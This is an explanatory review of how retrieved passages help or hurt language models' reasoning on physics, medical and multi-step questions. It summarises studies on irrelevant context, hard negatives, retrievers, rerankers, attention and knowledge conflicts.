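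Zheng and colleagues blame many of the losses on the retrievers, which chose problems with similar wording, whereas a physics specialist might have chosen problems that use the same theorem. In one example, the task was to find the torque on an electric dipole, a pair of opposite charges a small distance apart, in a changing electric field. The search returned a problem about a mass spectrometer, which sorts ions by mass, and another about an instrument that measures the atmosphere's electric field. Given these problems, GPT-3.5 wrote a cosine instead of a sine in the torque formula and scored 4, compared with 9 without them. A problem about a compass needle in a magnetic field would have been more useful, because its torque formula has the same form.

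Passages on the right topic may still not help. Another question was about a ball that bounces off a wall and returns to its launch point. The search found two other projectile problems, but their reference answers gave only the final results, a ratio and an angle, and not the range formula the question required. GPT-3.5 then set up equations, and its answer stated that they could be solved for the speed but did not solve them.

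The models also copied conditions from retrieved problems into the one they were solving, although the prompt told them not to. Zheng and colleagues don't report how often this happened, and their worked example is a poor illustration because the printed reference answer is the same as the model's faulty one. The same error would be serious in engineering, where a model might use one laminate's fibre content to calculate the strength of another.

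Retrieval's effect on GPT-3.5 depended on problem difficulty, as the break-even rule predicts. It lowered the model's average mark on easy problems from 9.4 to about 6.5 and raised it on the hardest from 1.2 to about 2.5. GPT-4's marks instead held steady or rose slightly on easy problems and fell on the hardest. When GPT-4 chose between its own answers with and without retrieval, its pass rate rose to between 27.0% and 28.5%.

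### What medical experts found in the retrieved passages

In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had experts check every step, whereas the physics study measured final marks and only sampled the passages. They surveyed 35 published studies to build a typical system. It searched 23.9 million PubMed articles, 29.9 million Wikipedia passages, and smaller sets of textbooks and clinical guidelines. MedCPT, an embedding model trained on PubMed search logs, picked 16 passages for each question. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B answered 100 questions from real patients and 100 in the style of the US medical licensing exam, with and without the passages, giving 800 answers.

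The judges used 1,924 "must-have" facts, drawn from experts' own answers, that an adequate answer has to include. Nine medical students compared each passage with every must-have fact for its question and counted the passage as relevant if it supported at least one, even partly. Nine residents and clinical fellows judged the answers without knowing which model wrote them or whether it had used retrieval. Together they made 80,482 judgements.

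Only 21.8% of the retrieved passages were relevant. The share was 28.1% for the patients' questions and 15.5% for the exam questions. For 31% of questions, none of the 16 passages was relevant. Together, the passages covered 40.7% of the must-have facts.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cited passages that were relevant | 41.3% | 43.0% |
| Share of relevant passages that the model cited | 48.5% | 27.4% |
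| Answers with no false statement, without retrieval | 68.0% | 39.5% |
| Answers with no false statement, with retrieval | 62.0% | 38.5% |

Both models did better than random selection, which would have picked a relevant passage about a fifth of the time. But more than half of the passages they cited were irrelevant, and they missed at least half of the relevant ones.

GPT-4o's fall from 68.0% to 62.0% amounts to 12 answers in 200, on a measure that fails an answer for one false statement. Its factual accuracy across individual statements fell by only 1.6 points. The experts agreed only moderately about which statements were factual, but the same person judged all four answers to each question, which makes the comparison fairer. The drop is therefore reasonable evidence that retrieval did not help GPT-4o, and weaker evidence of how much harm it did.

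Llama and GPT-4o made more factual errors when they cited irrelevant passages. When Llama cited a relevant passage, 94.0% of its statements were factual, compared with 85.3% when it cited an irrelevant one. For GPT-4o, the figures were 97.1% and 95.2%. Where the search missed the evidence for a must-have fact, Llama's coverage of those facts fell from 46.7% without retrieval to 39.4% with it. Where the search found the evidence and Llama cited it, coverage rose from 51.9% to 57.1%. These are correlations, and harder questions may account for some of the differences.

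The worst passages contained a word from the question but used it in a different sense. A search on whether poison ivy is contagious returned text about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama used some of it in its answer. In another case, GPT-4o gave 400 mg as the safest single dose of ibuprofen, citing a study that used that dose but did not address safety.

### Rewriting the question and filtering the results

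Kim and colleagues then tested two fixes. In the first, the model answers the question and gives its reasoning without looking anything up, and the system searches with this draft instead of the question. The draft names likely diagnoses and the signs that distinguish them, so its wording is more like that of a useful passage. In the skating example, a good draft would mention angular momentum, which would give the search a better chance of finding the passage about the star.

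The other fix is a filter, Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on the experts' verdicts on 3,200 question-passage pairs. It checks the 256 highest-ranked passages and discards those it classifies as useless. If none remain, the model answers without passages.

The team tested both fixes together on 2,374 new questions from five medical exam collections, with up to 32 passages per question.

| Model | Without retrieval | Ordinary retrieval | Retrieval with both fixes |
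|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.9% | 56.0% | 60.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.0% | 66.7% | 68.6% |
| MedGemma 27B (medical) | 71.4% | 70.3% | 72.0% |
| GPT-4o | 75.7% | 75.8% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2% | 76.2% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5% | 79.9% | 81.5% |

The fixes improved on ordinary retrieval for all nine models in the study, but the two strongest, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B, did best with no passages. MedGemma behaved much like a general model of similar accuracy, so its medical training did not noticeably change how much retrieval could help. For Llama 3.1 8B, rewriting alone brought accuracy to 58.7% and filtering alone to 57.8%.

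The pattern was sharper on 1,278 clinical cases from the JAMA journals. Ordinary retrieval cut GPT-5.4's accuracy from 85.4% to 80.4%, and the fixes raised it to 84.4%. Retrieval with the fixes raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 55.1% to 60.1%. Kim and colleagues suggest that strong models have already learned most of what these collections contain. They expect retrieval to remain useful for new guidelines, hospital protocols and patients' own records, which such tests rarely cover.

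Neither fix was reliable. In a closer check of 27 clinical cases, the share of relevant passages among the top eight rose from 41.7% to 53.7%, but 36.3% of the passages the model cited were still irrelevant. Rewriting also depends on the model's first guess. In one case, Llama's draft favoured a parvovirus infection, so the search looked for that disease and missed the evidence for the correct diagnosis, ehrlichiosis.

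### The collection, the chunks and the number of passages

Sometimes the collection does not contain the answer, but a top-*k* search still returns *k* passages unless the designer adds a filter or a minimum score. On PubMedQA, whose questions concern the findings of medical papers, Li and Zhu found that GPT-3.5 scored 68.5% with a medical collection and 57.4% with a general one. Switching between three embedding models changed the score by less than one point, so the choice of collection mattered more than the choice among these models. A narrow collection can also fail. In Kim and colleagues' tests, Wikipedia alone and medical reference works alone both lowered accuracy on the clinical cases, while the combined collection raised it.

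Cutting documents into chunks can separate a fact from the words that identify it. A test report may name the resin on one page and list strengths on another, so the chunk with the right number never mentions the material. In *SciRet*, Apurba, Hasan and colleagues (2026) compared ways of cutting up a thousand abstracts of coronavirus papers. Cutting after a fixed number of characters gave 69.2% of chunks clean boundaries, compared with 85.4% when sentences were kept whole. But clean boundaries don't restore a missing material name. Adding the source document's title to every chunk, as Yang and colleagues did in their retrieval test with 265 articles, does more to solve that problem.

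Specialised vocabulary makes it harder to tell relevant passages from irrelevant ones. In a small check by Apurba and colleagues, the embedding model BGE-M3 gave a related passage a similarity of 0.83 and an unrelated one 0.42 for a question about treatment. For a question built on a biomedical term, the scores were much closer, at 0.81 and 0.65. Product codes such as 8552 and 8552S are probably even harder to tell apart. BM25 can match an exact code but misses synonyms, and its top ten results in this study shared only three or four documents with those of the embedding model. Because the two methods find different documents, designers often combine their results.

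Setting *k*, the number of passages a search returns, too high adds irrelevant passages. If only one document in the collection states the satin laminate's limit of 113.7 ksi, a search with *k* = 16 returns at least 15 passages that do not. A search with too small a *k* may miss the document. In the expert evaluation, each increase in *k* up to 16 covered a few more must-have facts but lowered the share of relevant text.

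No single number of retrieved passages suits every task. Li and Zhu found that GPT-3.5 kept improving on MedQA, the licensing exam, up to 32 passages. On the physics problems, as the number of retrieved problems rose from one to three, GPT-4's pass rate fell steadily with two of the four retrievers, from 29.0% to 24.6% and from 26.4% to 22.4%. It showed no steady trend with the other two. The filter in the medical study lets the number of passages vary with the question.

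### Rerankers trained on web searches

A reranker should rank irrelevant passages lower, but many rerankers are trained on web searches. Apurba and colleagues reported that one such reranker made results worse on scientific text. The share of relevant documents among the top five fell from 0.600 to 0.404 in a collection of 1,000 papers, and to 0.368 in one of 5,000.

This is very weak evidence, partly because the test used only 15 questions. The researchers also counted the top three results of their own search, before reranking, as the relevant documents, without anyone judging their relevance. The original order therefore scored three out of three by definition, and reranking could only match or lower that score. The result shows that the reranker changed the top three results, but not whether the change improved them.

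Orlova, Gubina and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning-Driven RAG System Design*, provide better evidence. They ran 648 versions of a retrieval system in each of three areas of chemistry: a family of antibiotics, metal complexes, and nanomaterials that act like enzymes. Each version answered 50 questions per area, each linked to the paper that answers it. They then fitted a statistical model to predict performance from each version's settings.

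On average, reranking made results worse in two of the three areas. Combining keyword and vector search made little difference in any of them, while the effects of chunk size and the number of passages repeatedly depended on the other settings. These averages depend on which settings the researchers tried, and the size of the effects changed when they added another language model. The results support testing a reranker on one's own documents before relying on it, but they don't rule out that a reranker trained on chemistry would help.

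### BRIGHT and the progress of retrievers

*BRIGHT*, which Hongjin Su and colleagues published in 2025, is the standard test of searches that require reasoning. It has 1,384 real questions in 12 subsets, which cover biology, economics, programming, mathematics and other fields. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) describes how it was built. For questions from the StackExchange forums, annotators took the web pages that good answers linked to as gold passages, then used Google to find hard negatives, which are pages on the same topic that don't help answer the question. For the mathematics questions, the gold documents include solved problems that use the same theorem or technique, which is what the skating question required.

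Scores are nDCG@10, which counts the gold documents among the top ten results and gives more credit to higher ranks. A gold document at rank *r* adds 1/log₂(*r* + 1), and the total is divided by that of a perfect ranking. If a question has one gold document, the score out of 100 is 100 when that document comes first, 50 when it comes third, and 0 when it falls outside the top ten.

When BRIGHT appeared, the embedding model that led a general benchmark with 59.0 scored 18.3 on BRIGHT. Later general-purpose models have not closed the gap. *Retrieval Grounding Latent Reasoning for Dense Retrieval* (2026) lists Qwen3-Embedding-8B at 14.0, below the 14.5 of simple word matching with BM25. Models trained for such searches do better, according to figures collected in *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* (2026).

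| What the search must find | BM25 | ReasonIR-8B | DIVER-Retriever (4B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages that answer biology questions | 18.9 | 26.2 | 41.8 |
| Solved problems that use the same theorem | 10.4 | 31.9 | 38.4 |
| The theorem that a problem needs | 4.9 | 27.2 | 37.3 |
| Olympiad mathematics problems with the same technique | 6.2 | 14.7 | 10.7 |
| Average of all 12 subsets | 14.5 | 24.4 | 28.9 |

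Reasoning before the search helps further. The retriever in *Learning When to Think* (2026), which writes out its own reasoning when a question calls for it, scored 34.7. Rerankers can also help, though less than they do in web search. The reranker in *DecisionRank* (2026) raised the score on a web search test from 39.3 to 64.3, but on BRIGHT only from 30.6 to 36.9. On a set of medical searches that also require reasoning, it raised the score from 24.7 to 43.6.

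The highest scores come from agents, which are language models that search repeatedly and revise their queries as they reason. An agent described in *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) and the system INF-X-Retriever held the top two places on BRIGHT's leaderboard in March 2026. The agent in *A New Role for Relevance* (2026) scored 53.4, but on only four of the 12 subsets, so its score is not comparable with the averages above.

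These scores give a rough estimate of how much of the problem better retrievers have removed by late 2026. The best system above that searches only once scores 36.9, which closes about 26% of the gap between BM25's 14.5 and a perfect 100. The agent closed between 40% and 50%, depending on which four subsets it faced, because BM25's average ranges from 7 to 22 across possible sets of four. Both estimates are probably a little low, because BRIGHT counts a useful page as wrong if no answer linked to it, so even an ideal search would score below 100.

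Olympiad problems most need a search that finds mathematics problems solved by the same technique, and progress on this has been slow. The best score among the retrievers in the table is 14.7, which closes about 9% of the gap.

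## How does irrelevant text derail multi-step reasoning?

Irrelevant text does the most harm when it resembles something the problem needs. A model may take a number or a condition from it at an early step, and the error then carries through the later steps. Text on an unrelated subject usually does less harm, although a large amount of it can still lower scores. Strong recent models often recognise passages that do not apply, but even they can score several points lower on hard problems when such passages are included.

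### One extra sentence

Shi, Chen and colleagues ran the best-known early experiment in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023). They chose 100 school arithmetic problems that a model could already solve and added one irrelevant sentence to each. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the task is to find Jessica's age. The added sentence compares Jessica's age twenty years ago with that of Claire's father, which doesn't change the answer of 24.

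Codex, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3 family, solved 95.0% of the original problems when it wrote out its steps. When an irrelevant sentence was added, it solved 72.4%. Each of the 100 problems had many versions, and Codex solved every tested version of only 6 problems.

How closely the added irrelevant sentence resembled the problem mattered most. Codex scored 80.7% when the sentence was off-topic and 63.1% when it was on-topic. It also did worse when the sentence referred to a character in the problem (68.3%) than when it did not (76.6%). The size of the number in the sentence mattered less.

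In one example, Maria's soap costs $8 a bar and each bar lasts two months, so a year's supply costs $48. The problem also included an irrelevant sentence about her neighbour buying shampoo every 10 months. Using a prompt that splits a problem into smaller questions, Codex first worked out what Maria spends on soap every 10 months. It got $80, multiplied that by 12 and answered $960. The 10-month figure had changed how Codex split up the problem, and the later steps built on that error.

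Other researchers have since made such tests harder and more systematic. *Implicit Reasoning Steering via Concept Chaining* (2026) lists five successors, including GSM-DC. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) introduced GSM-DC in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* and found that irrelevant context affected both the path a model chose through a problem and the accuracy of its arithmetic.

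A newer test surrounds the problem with other complete problems, which is closer to a context full of retrieved passages. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (Gupta, Liu and Zou, 2026) applied it to five open models of 4 to 14 billion weights. Accuracy on arithmetic problems and on chains of linked facts held up fairly well as the number of these distractors rose. Arithmetic scores fell when the distractors were on the same topic but called for a different operation. Similar distractors did not lower scores on the chains, because the entities named in the question identified the right chain.

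Reordering the information reduced accuracy much more. The models solved 89.5% of arithmetic problems in their normal order and 76.3% when the researchers shuffled the sentences within each problem. When they mixed sentences from different problems, accuracy fell to 55.1%. Accuracy on the chains fell from 97.9% to 83.7% under the same treatment. A retrieval system may do something similar when it cuts documents into chunks and pastes them in order of similarity, so some of the harm from retrieval may come from scattered evidence rather than irrelevant evidence.

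### NoisyBench

The broadest test of reasoning models so far is NoisyBench, which Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Lost in the Noise*. It combines 11 existing tests of four kinds: answering from retrieved documents, reasoning, alignment (such as resisting social bias) and using software tools. Seven models answered 2,766 questions under each of four conditions:

- no distractors
- 100 randomly chosen documents
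- 20 randomly chosen chat histories between other users and a chatbot
- hard negatives

These are the results of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the seven without distractors, on the tests that most resemble technical question answering.

| Test | No distractors | Random documents | Random chats | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 84.4 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
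| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| BBEH-Mini (logical reasoning) | 70.2 | 66.3 | 58.5 | 35.2 |
| MuSiQue (joining facts from several passages) | 87.3 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 37.4 |
| MultihopRAG (joining facts from several documents) | 84.0 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 33.0 |
| SealQA (questions that need a web search) | 65.6 | 65.1 | 64.8 | 64.0 |

Random text lowered scores on MuSiQue by about two points, while hard negatives, which are passages that resemble the right one, lowered them by 50. The model has to find its facts in the text, so a similar passage can supply a wrong fact. On mathematics problems, which already contain everything the model needs, hard negatives did no more harm than random text. The 2025 AIME had only 30 problems, however, so each of the three drops amounts to one or two problems.

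The GPQA result is the most worrying for a technical user, because adding random documents on everyday subjects lowered the score by 12.4 points, nearly as much as hard negatives did. Part of this drop may be due to length, since the random condition added 100 documents to a short question.

Lee and colleagues summarise each model's performance in one average:

| Model | No distractors | Random documents | Random chats | Hard negatives |
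|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6 | 65.2 | 56.9 | 45.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

These averages are harmonic means (the number of tests divided by the sum of the reciprocals of the scores), so a single very low score pulls them down sharply. The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, comes from the smallest DeepSeek model, whose score on one tool-use test fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The ordinary average of that model's 11 scores falls from 48.5 to 26.8, a drop of 45%. Using ordinary averages also reduces Gemini 2.5 Pro's drop with hard negatives from 38% to 29%. Ordinary averages describe the losses better, though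 the losses are still large.

The scoring also hides some of the damage. On most of the tests, a model gets credit for a question if at least one of several attempts, usually eight, is right. If a distractor cut the chance of solving a problem from 90% to 50% per attempt, at least one of eight attempts would still succeed 99.6% of the time. The score would hardly change, but a user who asked only once would get a wrong answer five times as often.

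Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the hard negatives for the reasoning and alignment tests, and was then one of the models tested on them. A filter removed any that changed the answer or gave it away. A passage written to look helpful may be more distracting than one that a search would return. The hard negatives for MuSiQue, MultihopRAG and SealQA came with those benchmarks, so among the worst results in the first table, only those for BBEH-Mini depend on passages Gemini wrote.

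Susceptibility to irrelevant text also varies widely between models. On MultihopRAG, hard negatives cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 51 points and GPT-OSS 120B's by less than five.

Lee and colleagues also argue that random text alone can bring out social bias. They cite scores on BBQ, a test of such bias, which fell from 94.0 to 60.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 93.0 to 33.7 for DeepSeek-R1. But their table lists both results under hard negatives. With random documents, the two models scored 90.0 and 87.0, much smaller drops than they suggest.

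### How attention goes to the wrong text

A language model gathers information from its context through attention heads, small components in each layer. At each step, a head scores every token so far and converts the scores into weights that add up to one. The weight on token *j* is exp(*z*ⱼ) divided by the sum of exp(*z*) over all the tokens, where *z* is a token's score. Any weight on irrelevant text therefore leaves less for the evidence and the question.

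Lee and colleagues gave the small Qwen3 model simple problems padded with irrelevant facts, such as the probable weights of a cat and a dog. The model attended to these facts much more when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. This correlation doesn't show that the irrelevant facts caused the errors, since a model that has already made a mistake may attend more widely to the text.

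Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, provide better evidence because they changed the model's attention and measured the result. They put other text in front of unfinished sentences such as "The capital of Germany is". The table shows how each addition changed the model's logit for "Berlin", which is its score before conversion to a probability.

| Text placed in front | Change in the score for "Berlin" |
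|---|---|
| "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
| "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
| "Calculator." | −0.2 |
| "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
| A longer sentence about computers | −2.3 |

If no other score changed, a fall of 1.1 in the score for "Berlin" would cut its odds to a third, and a fall of 2.3 to a tenth. A single random word had almost no effect, but a meaningful sentence on another subject did substantial harm.

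The researchers then identified about ten attention heads in each model, roughly 1% of the total, that attended to the irrelevant text and contributed less to the right answer. Blocking those heads from reading the added text recovered, on average, 57% of the accuracy lost on four other tasks and largely preserved the benefit of helpful passages. The heads did promote words related to the distractor, but the right answer lost support mainly because the question itself contributed less, as would be expected if the question and the added text compete for a fixed amount of attention. The detailed analysis used short completions and base models with at most eight billion parameters, so it explains how a single step can fail but does not cover long reasoning.

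### The first 10% of hard negatives

Competition for attention also predicts that the first few hard negatives should do most of the harm. *The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) tested this with contexts of fixed length, from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. Each contained one gold passage among many distractors. Some distractors were hard negatives, Wikipedia passages that matched the question's words but did not contain the answer. The rest were either random Wikipedia passages or repeated filler ("The grass is green. The sky is blue."). The share of hard negatives ranged from 0% to 100%, with 200 questions at each setting.

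If each hard negative did the same damage, the first 10% would cause a tenth of the total loss. The results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with 128,000 tokens and easy filler, were very different:

| Questions | No hard negatives | 10% | 100% | Share of the loss from the first 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 87.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 58% |
| TriviaQA | 96.0% | 83.5% | 77.5% | 68% |
| PopQA | 92.0% | 78.5% | 75.0% | 79% |
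| HotpotQA | 70.0% | 47.5% | 48.0% | All of it |

The paper's text gives the 58% on Natural Questions as the result for Qwen2.5-7B, but its detailed tables put that model at 63%.

Gao and colleagues explain the curve with the attention formula. Let *p* be the share of distractor tokens that belong to hard negatives. The gold passage then receives this share of a head's attention:

α(*p*) = 1 / (1 + (1 − *p*)*a* + *pb* + *c*)

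*a* is the total pull of the distractors, relative to the gold passage, if all of them were easy, *b* is their pull if all were hard, and *c* is a constant that covers the question and instructions. In the heads of Llama 3.1 8B that fetch evidence, each hard token attracted on average about 340 times as much weight as an easy one. If the all-easy distractors have a total pull of 1, then when 10% of the distractor tokens are hard (*p* = 10%), the hard tokens contribute 0.1 × 340 = 34 and the easy ones 0.9. The total is about 35 times higher, and the gold passage's share of attention has shrunk by nearly the same factor. Making the remaining 90% hard as well multiplies the total by only about another ten.

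Accuracy falls much less than attention to the evidence does, because a model needs only enough of that attention to use the evidence. Sharpening the attention weights, a remedy based on the theory, should favour the gold passage, but it lowered accuracy at every mixture. Gao and colleagues think this is because the model learned to work with the original weights.

The size of the effect depends on context length and the kind of question. In a 4,000-token context, which is closer to what many retrieval systems supply, raising the share of hard negatives to 10% did no harm on Natural Questions. Filling the context with them lowered the score by only 6.5 points. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from different documents, filling the context with hard negatives lowered the score by 19.5 points, nine of which came from the first 10%.

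The easy filler also inflates the baseline score. With random Wikipedia passages instead, Llama 3.1 8B scored 49.0% on HotpotQA at 128,000 tokens when none of the distractors were hard negatives and 48.0% when all of them were, so in that setting unrelated prose was about as harmful as look-alike passages. Length alone also accounts for much of the loss. Gradually removing hard negatives from a long context helped no more than removing random passages until fewer than 44% of the remaining distractors were hard.

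A retriever chooses passages for their similarity to the question, so most of its mistakes are hard negatives, passages that resemble the question but don't help answer it. Kim and colleagues found that only about a fifth of retrieved medical passages were relevant, which puts the share of irrelevant text in an ordinary system far beyond the first 10%. The results for short contexts full of hard negatives are therefore the better guide to such a system. They show a modest loss on questions about single facts and a larger one on questions that take several steps.

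### Longer reasoning and lower accuracy

Longer reasoning often accompanies worse answers when retrieved text includes distractors, even though a model could use the extra steps to check each passage and dismiss the useless ones. Lee and colleagues sorted questions into five groups by how closely the distractor resembled the question. As resemblance increased, the models wrote more reasoning and got fewer answers right. Longer distractors did not lead to longer reasoning, so the extra steps seem to come from considering plausible passages rather than reading more text. In a separate test with zero to ten hard negatives, the models' uncertainty about each next token rose with each one added.

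Lee and colleagues describe inverse scaling, in which more computation gives worse results. They compare different questions, and a hard question can cause both long reasoning and a wrong answer, so their evidence doesn't show that a model would do better if its reasoning were cut short.

*Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026), a study of images, supports the same conclusion. It found that models trained to reason generally mentioned irrelevant objects more often than the models they came from, even when only wrong answers were counted. Once a model had treated an irrelevant object as evidence, it tended to build on that in its later reasoning.

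Reasoning models nevertheless did better than other models in a test with faulty retrieval, described below. Training a model to reason probably helps on balance, but an unusually long chain of reasoning on a particular question may be a sign that something has gone wrong.

### Errors carried forward

When a model writes out its reasoning, each step becomes part of the context for the next. *The Readout Shortcut* (2026) describes a test in which researchers inserted a wrong number into small models' arithmetic reasoning, after the step that gave the right answer. The models usually copied the number as their final result when the wording presented it as an answer, but did so much less often when the number appeared alone. A passage that supplies a wrong value in a plausible form could have the same effect if the model writes that value into its reasoning.

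A simple calculation shows how much small errors can matter over several steps. The designer's question about a satin and a plain-weave laminate takes about six:

1. Find the satin's strength limit.
2. Find the tape's limit.
3. Halve the tape's limit to match a fabric.
4. Compare the result with the satin's limit.
5. Work out how much more often the yarns bend in a plain weave.
6. Decide what that does to the strength.

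If a model gets each step right 97% of the time, it completes all six steps correctly with probability 0.97⁶, or 83%. If distractors reduce the reliability of each step to 92%, that probability falls to 0.92⁶, or 61%. With 20 steps, the probabilities would be 54% and 19%.

These numbers are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that errors at different steps are independent and that the model never recovers from a mistake. If all the errors fell on the same questions, 92% reliability at each step would give 92% overall. If the model corrected half of its errors, its effective reliability would be 96% per step and 78% over six steps.

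The 2023 arithmetic experiment suggests that assuming independent errors at each step underestimates accuracy, at least when there is only one distractor. Codex solved 73.5% of the two-step problems that contained an irrelevant sentence. If errors were independent, that would imply about 86% reliability per step and at most 63% accuracy on longer problems, but Codex solved 70.8% of them. A likely reason is that one irrelevant sentence can usually mislead a model at only one or two points, however long the problem is. With several misleading passages, each affecting a different step, accuracy would be closer to the estimate that assumes independence.

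Recovering from an error depends on whether anyone can notice it. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) describes a game in which one player tries to identify an article from a set by asking another player a series of questions. The questioner cannot detect a wrong answer, so every round after one is wasted. With 16 articles, five leading models made no such errors in 40 games, while Claude Opus 5 gave a wrong answer in five of its eight games. The game contains no irrelevant text, but it shows that one undetected error can ruin an otherwise sound chain of reasoning, even with a recent model.

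### Agents that trust what they fetch

An agent chooses its own searches and tool calls, so it can bring distractors into its context. Lee and colleagues gave reasoning models tools such as a search function and a calculator. The tools improved the results when there were no distractors, but in all three conditions with distractors, the models did worse with tools than without them.

The researchers suggest three reasons why irrelevant text derails agents. Agents tend to treat tool outputs as reliable evidence. A guess based on a distractor goes back into the context and influences the next plan. A misled agent also writes poor search queries, which bring in more irrelevant text. All three are plausible, but the comparison between agents and plain models does not show how much each contributes.

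The best search systems on the BRIGHT test were also agents. Repeated searching gives an agent more chances to find the right passage, but also to pick up a wrong one. Whether it helps overall probably depends on how well the agent discards irrelevant passages.

### Evidence that models can ignore irrelevant text

Irrelevant text does not always hurt performance. In the capital-city example, a sentence about France raised the score for "Berlin", presumably because it showed the model what kind of answer to give. *MUDDLE* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Florin Cuconasu and colleagues as evidence that some off-topic documents can improve answers. On SealQA, none of NoisyBench's distractors lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by more than 1.6 points.

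The strongest evidence that good models cope with irrelevant text comes from *IRB* (Do, Taleka and colleagues, 2026). The researchers generated 1,000 questions from recent Wikipedia articles and gave each model the top five documents from a search. They compared questions where the search had found every necessary document with questions where it had missed at least one. Judges marked each answer as right, wrong or not attempted.

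| Model | Wrong, all documents found | Wrong, documents missing | No answer, all documents found | No answer, documents missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 15.5% | 18.1% | 1.8% | 26.5% |
| GPT-5 mini (reasoning) | 16.6% | 15.4% | 4.0% | 39.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B (reasoning) | 22.1% | 25.2% | 3.5% | 33.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 20.0% | 25.7% | 3.8% | 38.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.3% | 18.3% | 10.0% | 52.0% |
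| GPT-4.1 | 22.4% | 31.0% | 3.4% | 30.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 26.3% | 35.3% | 1.9% | 26.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 25.7% | 36.6% | 4.1% | 30.1% |

When the search failed, GPT-5 gave wrong answers only slightly more often but declined to answer far more often. Do and colleagues conclude that leading models already read documents reliably and that better search would improve results more than a better model would. Their result fits the reasoning models and Llama 3.3 70B, but the other three models' rates of wrong answers rose by 9 to 11 points when documents were missing.

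The prompt favoured caution by encouraging models to admit when they did not know, and the questions had short factual answers. Only about 6% of the questions required two steps. With retrieval, GPT-5 answered 71.0% of these correctly, compared with 83.5% of the single-step questions, although about 60 two-step questions are too few for a precise estimate. The experiment is good evidence that a strong model can reject a useless passage when looking up a fact, but it provides little evidence about whether it can do so during a long derivation, where the passage may match one of the steps.

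*MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder kind of distractor, a true statement about the wrong case, which is common in technical collections. For a question about California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015, for example, the passage might give the correct figure for 2016. The Toray data sheet in the designer's example is the same kind of distractor, since its strengths are correct for a different material.

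They gave 959 multiple-choice questions to six open models of 8 to 32 billion weights and looked only at questions that each model could answer without any passages. With the passage about the wrong case alone, the models switched to its answer on 29.3% of those questions. With the gold passage beside it, they did so on 0.9%. (Passages that make false claims about the right case did far more damage, and raise separate questions about trust.)

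When asked whether such a passage applied to the question, the models recognised the mismatch only 62.4% of the time. Even when they judged a passage correctly, they still chose its answer on 20.3% of the questions if they saw it alone. A missing gold passage is therefore a much bigger risk than an extra near-miss. But the models had to choose an option letter without reasoning first, and each question depended on a single fact. The test's 0.9% is probably too optimistic for problems that require finding several values and keeping each one matched to its conditions.

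### The newest models

GPT-5.4 mini lost 6.3 points when its context contained outdated documents as well as the right ones, according to *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026). The type of distractor mattered more than the number of outdated documents or the position of the right one, neither of which made a significant difference. The researchers also found that tests with only outdated documents as distractors underestimate the difficulty. Models were much better at choosing evidence when the prompt told them to judge each document explicitly.

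The team left out larger models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 because testing one could cost nearly $900. Kim and colleagues did include the full GPT-5.4 in their medical tests, where ordinary retrieval lowered its score on the JAMA clinical cases from 85 to 80. The retrieved passages must therefore have spoiled at least about 6% of the answers it would otherwise have got right, and more if they also corrected some of its errors. These cases require several steps of diagnosis, so they are closer to engineering problems than short factual questions are.

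Wang, Chu and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to help word the passages in *MisleadQA*, and used both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to check the questions, but they ran the test on much smaller open models. The loss on the clinical cases is therefore the best available guide to how retrieved text affects a strong model on a hard problem, though it may overstate the effect on later models.

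## What does a model do when a passage contradicts what it learned?

A knowledge conflict occurs when a passage contradicts a model's parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training. Most recent models adopt the passage's claim, often even when they answer correctly without it. How readily they do so varies widely between models and with the wording of the prompt. Further training on a field can cause the opposite problem, where a model gains nothing from a correct document.

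### Two opposite errors

The proton's radius illustrates both errors. CODATA, the committee that recommends values for physical constants, put it at 0.8751 femtometres in its 2014 list and 0.84075 in its 2022 list. The Particle Data Group's *p CHARGE RADIUS*, a page in the standard reference tables of particle physics, gives both values. Experiments on muonic hydrogen, in which a heavier relative of the electron orbits the proton, had pointed to the smaller value since 2010. The old value is 4% larger. The proton's size shifts hydrogen's energy levels in proportion to the square of the radius, so a calculation that uses the old value overstates that shift by 8%.

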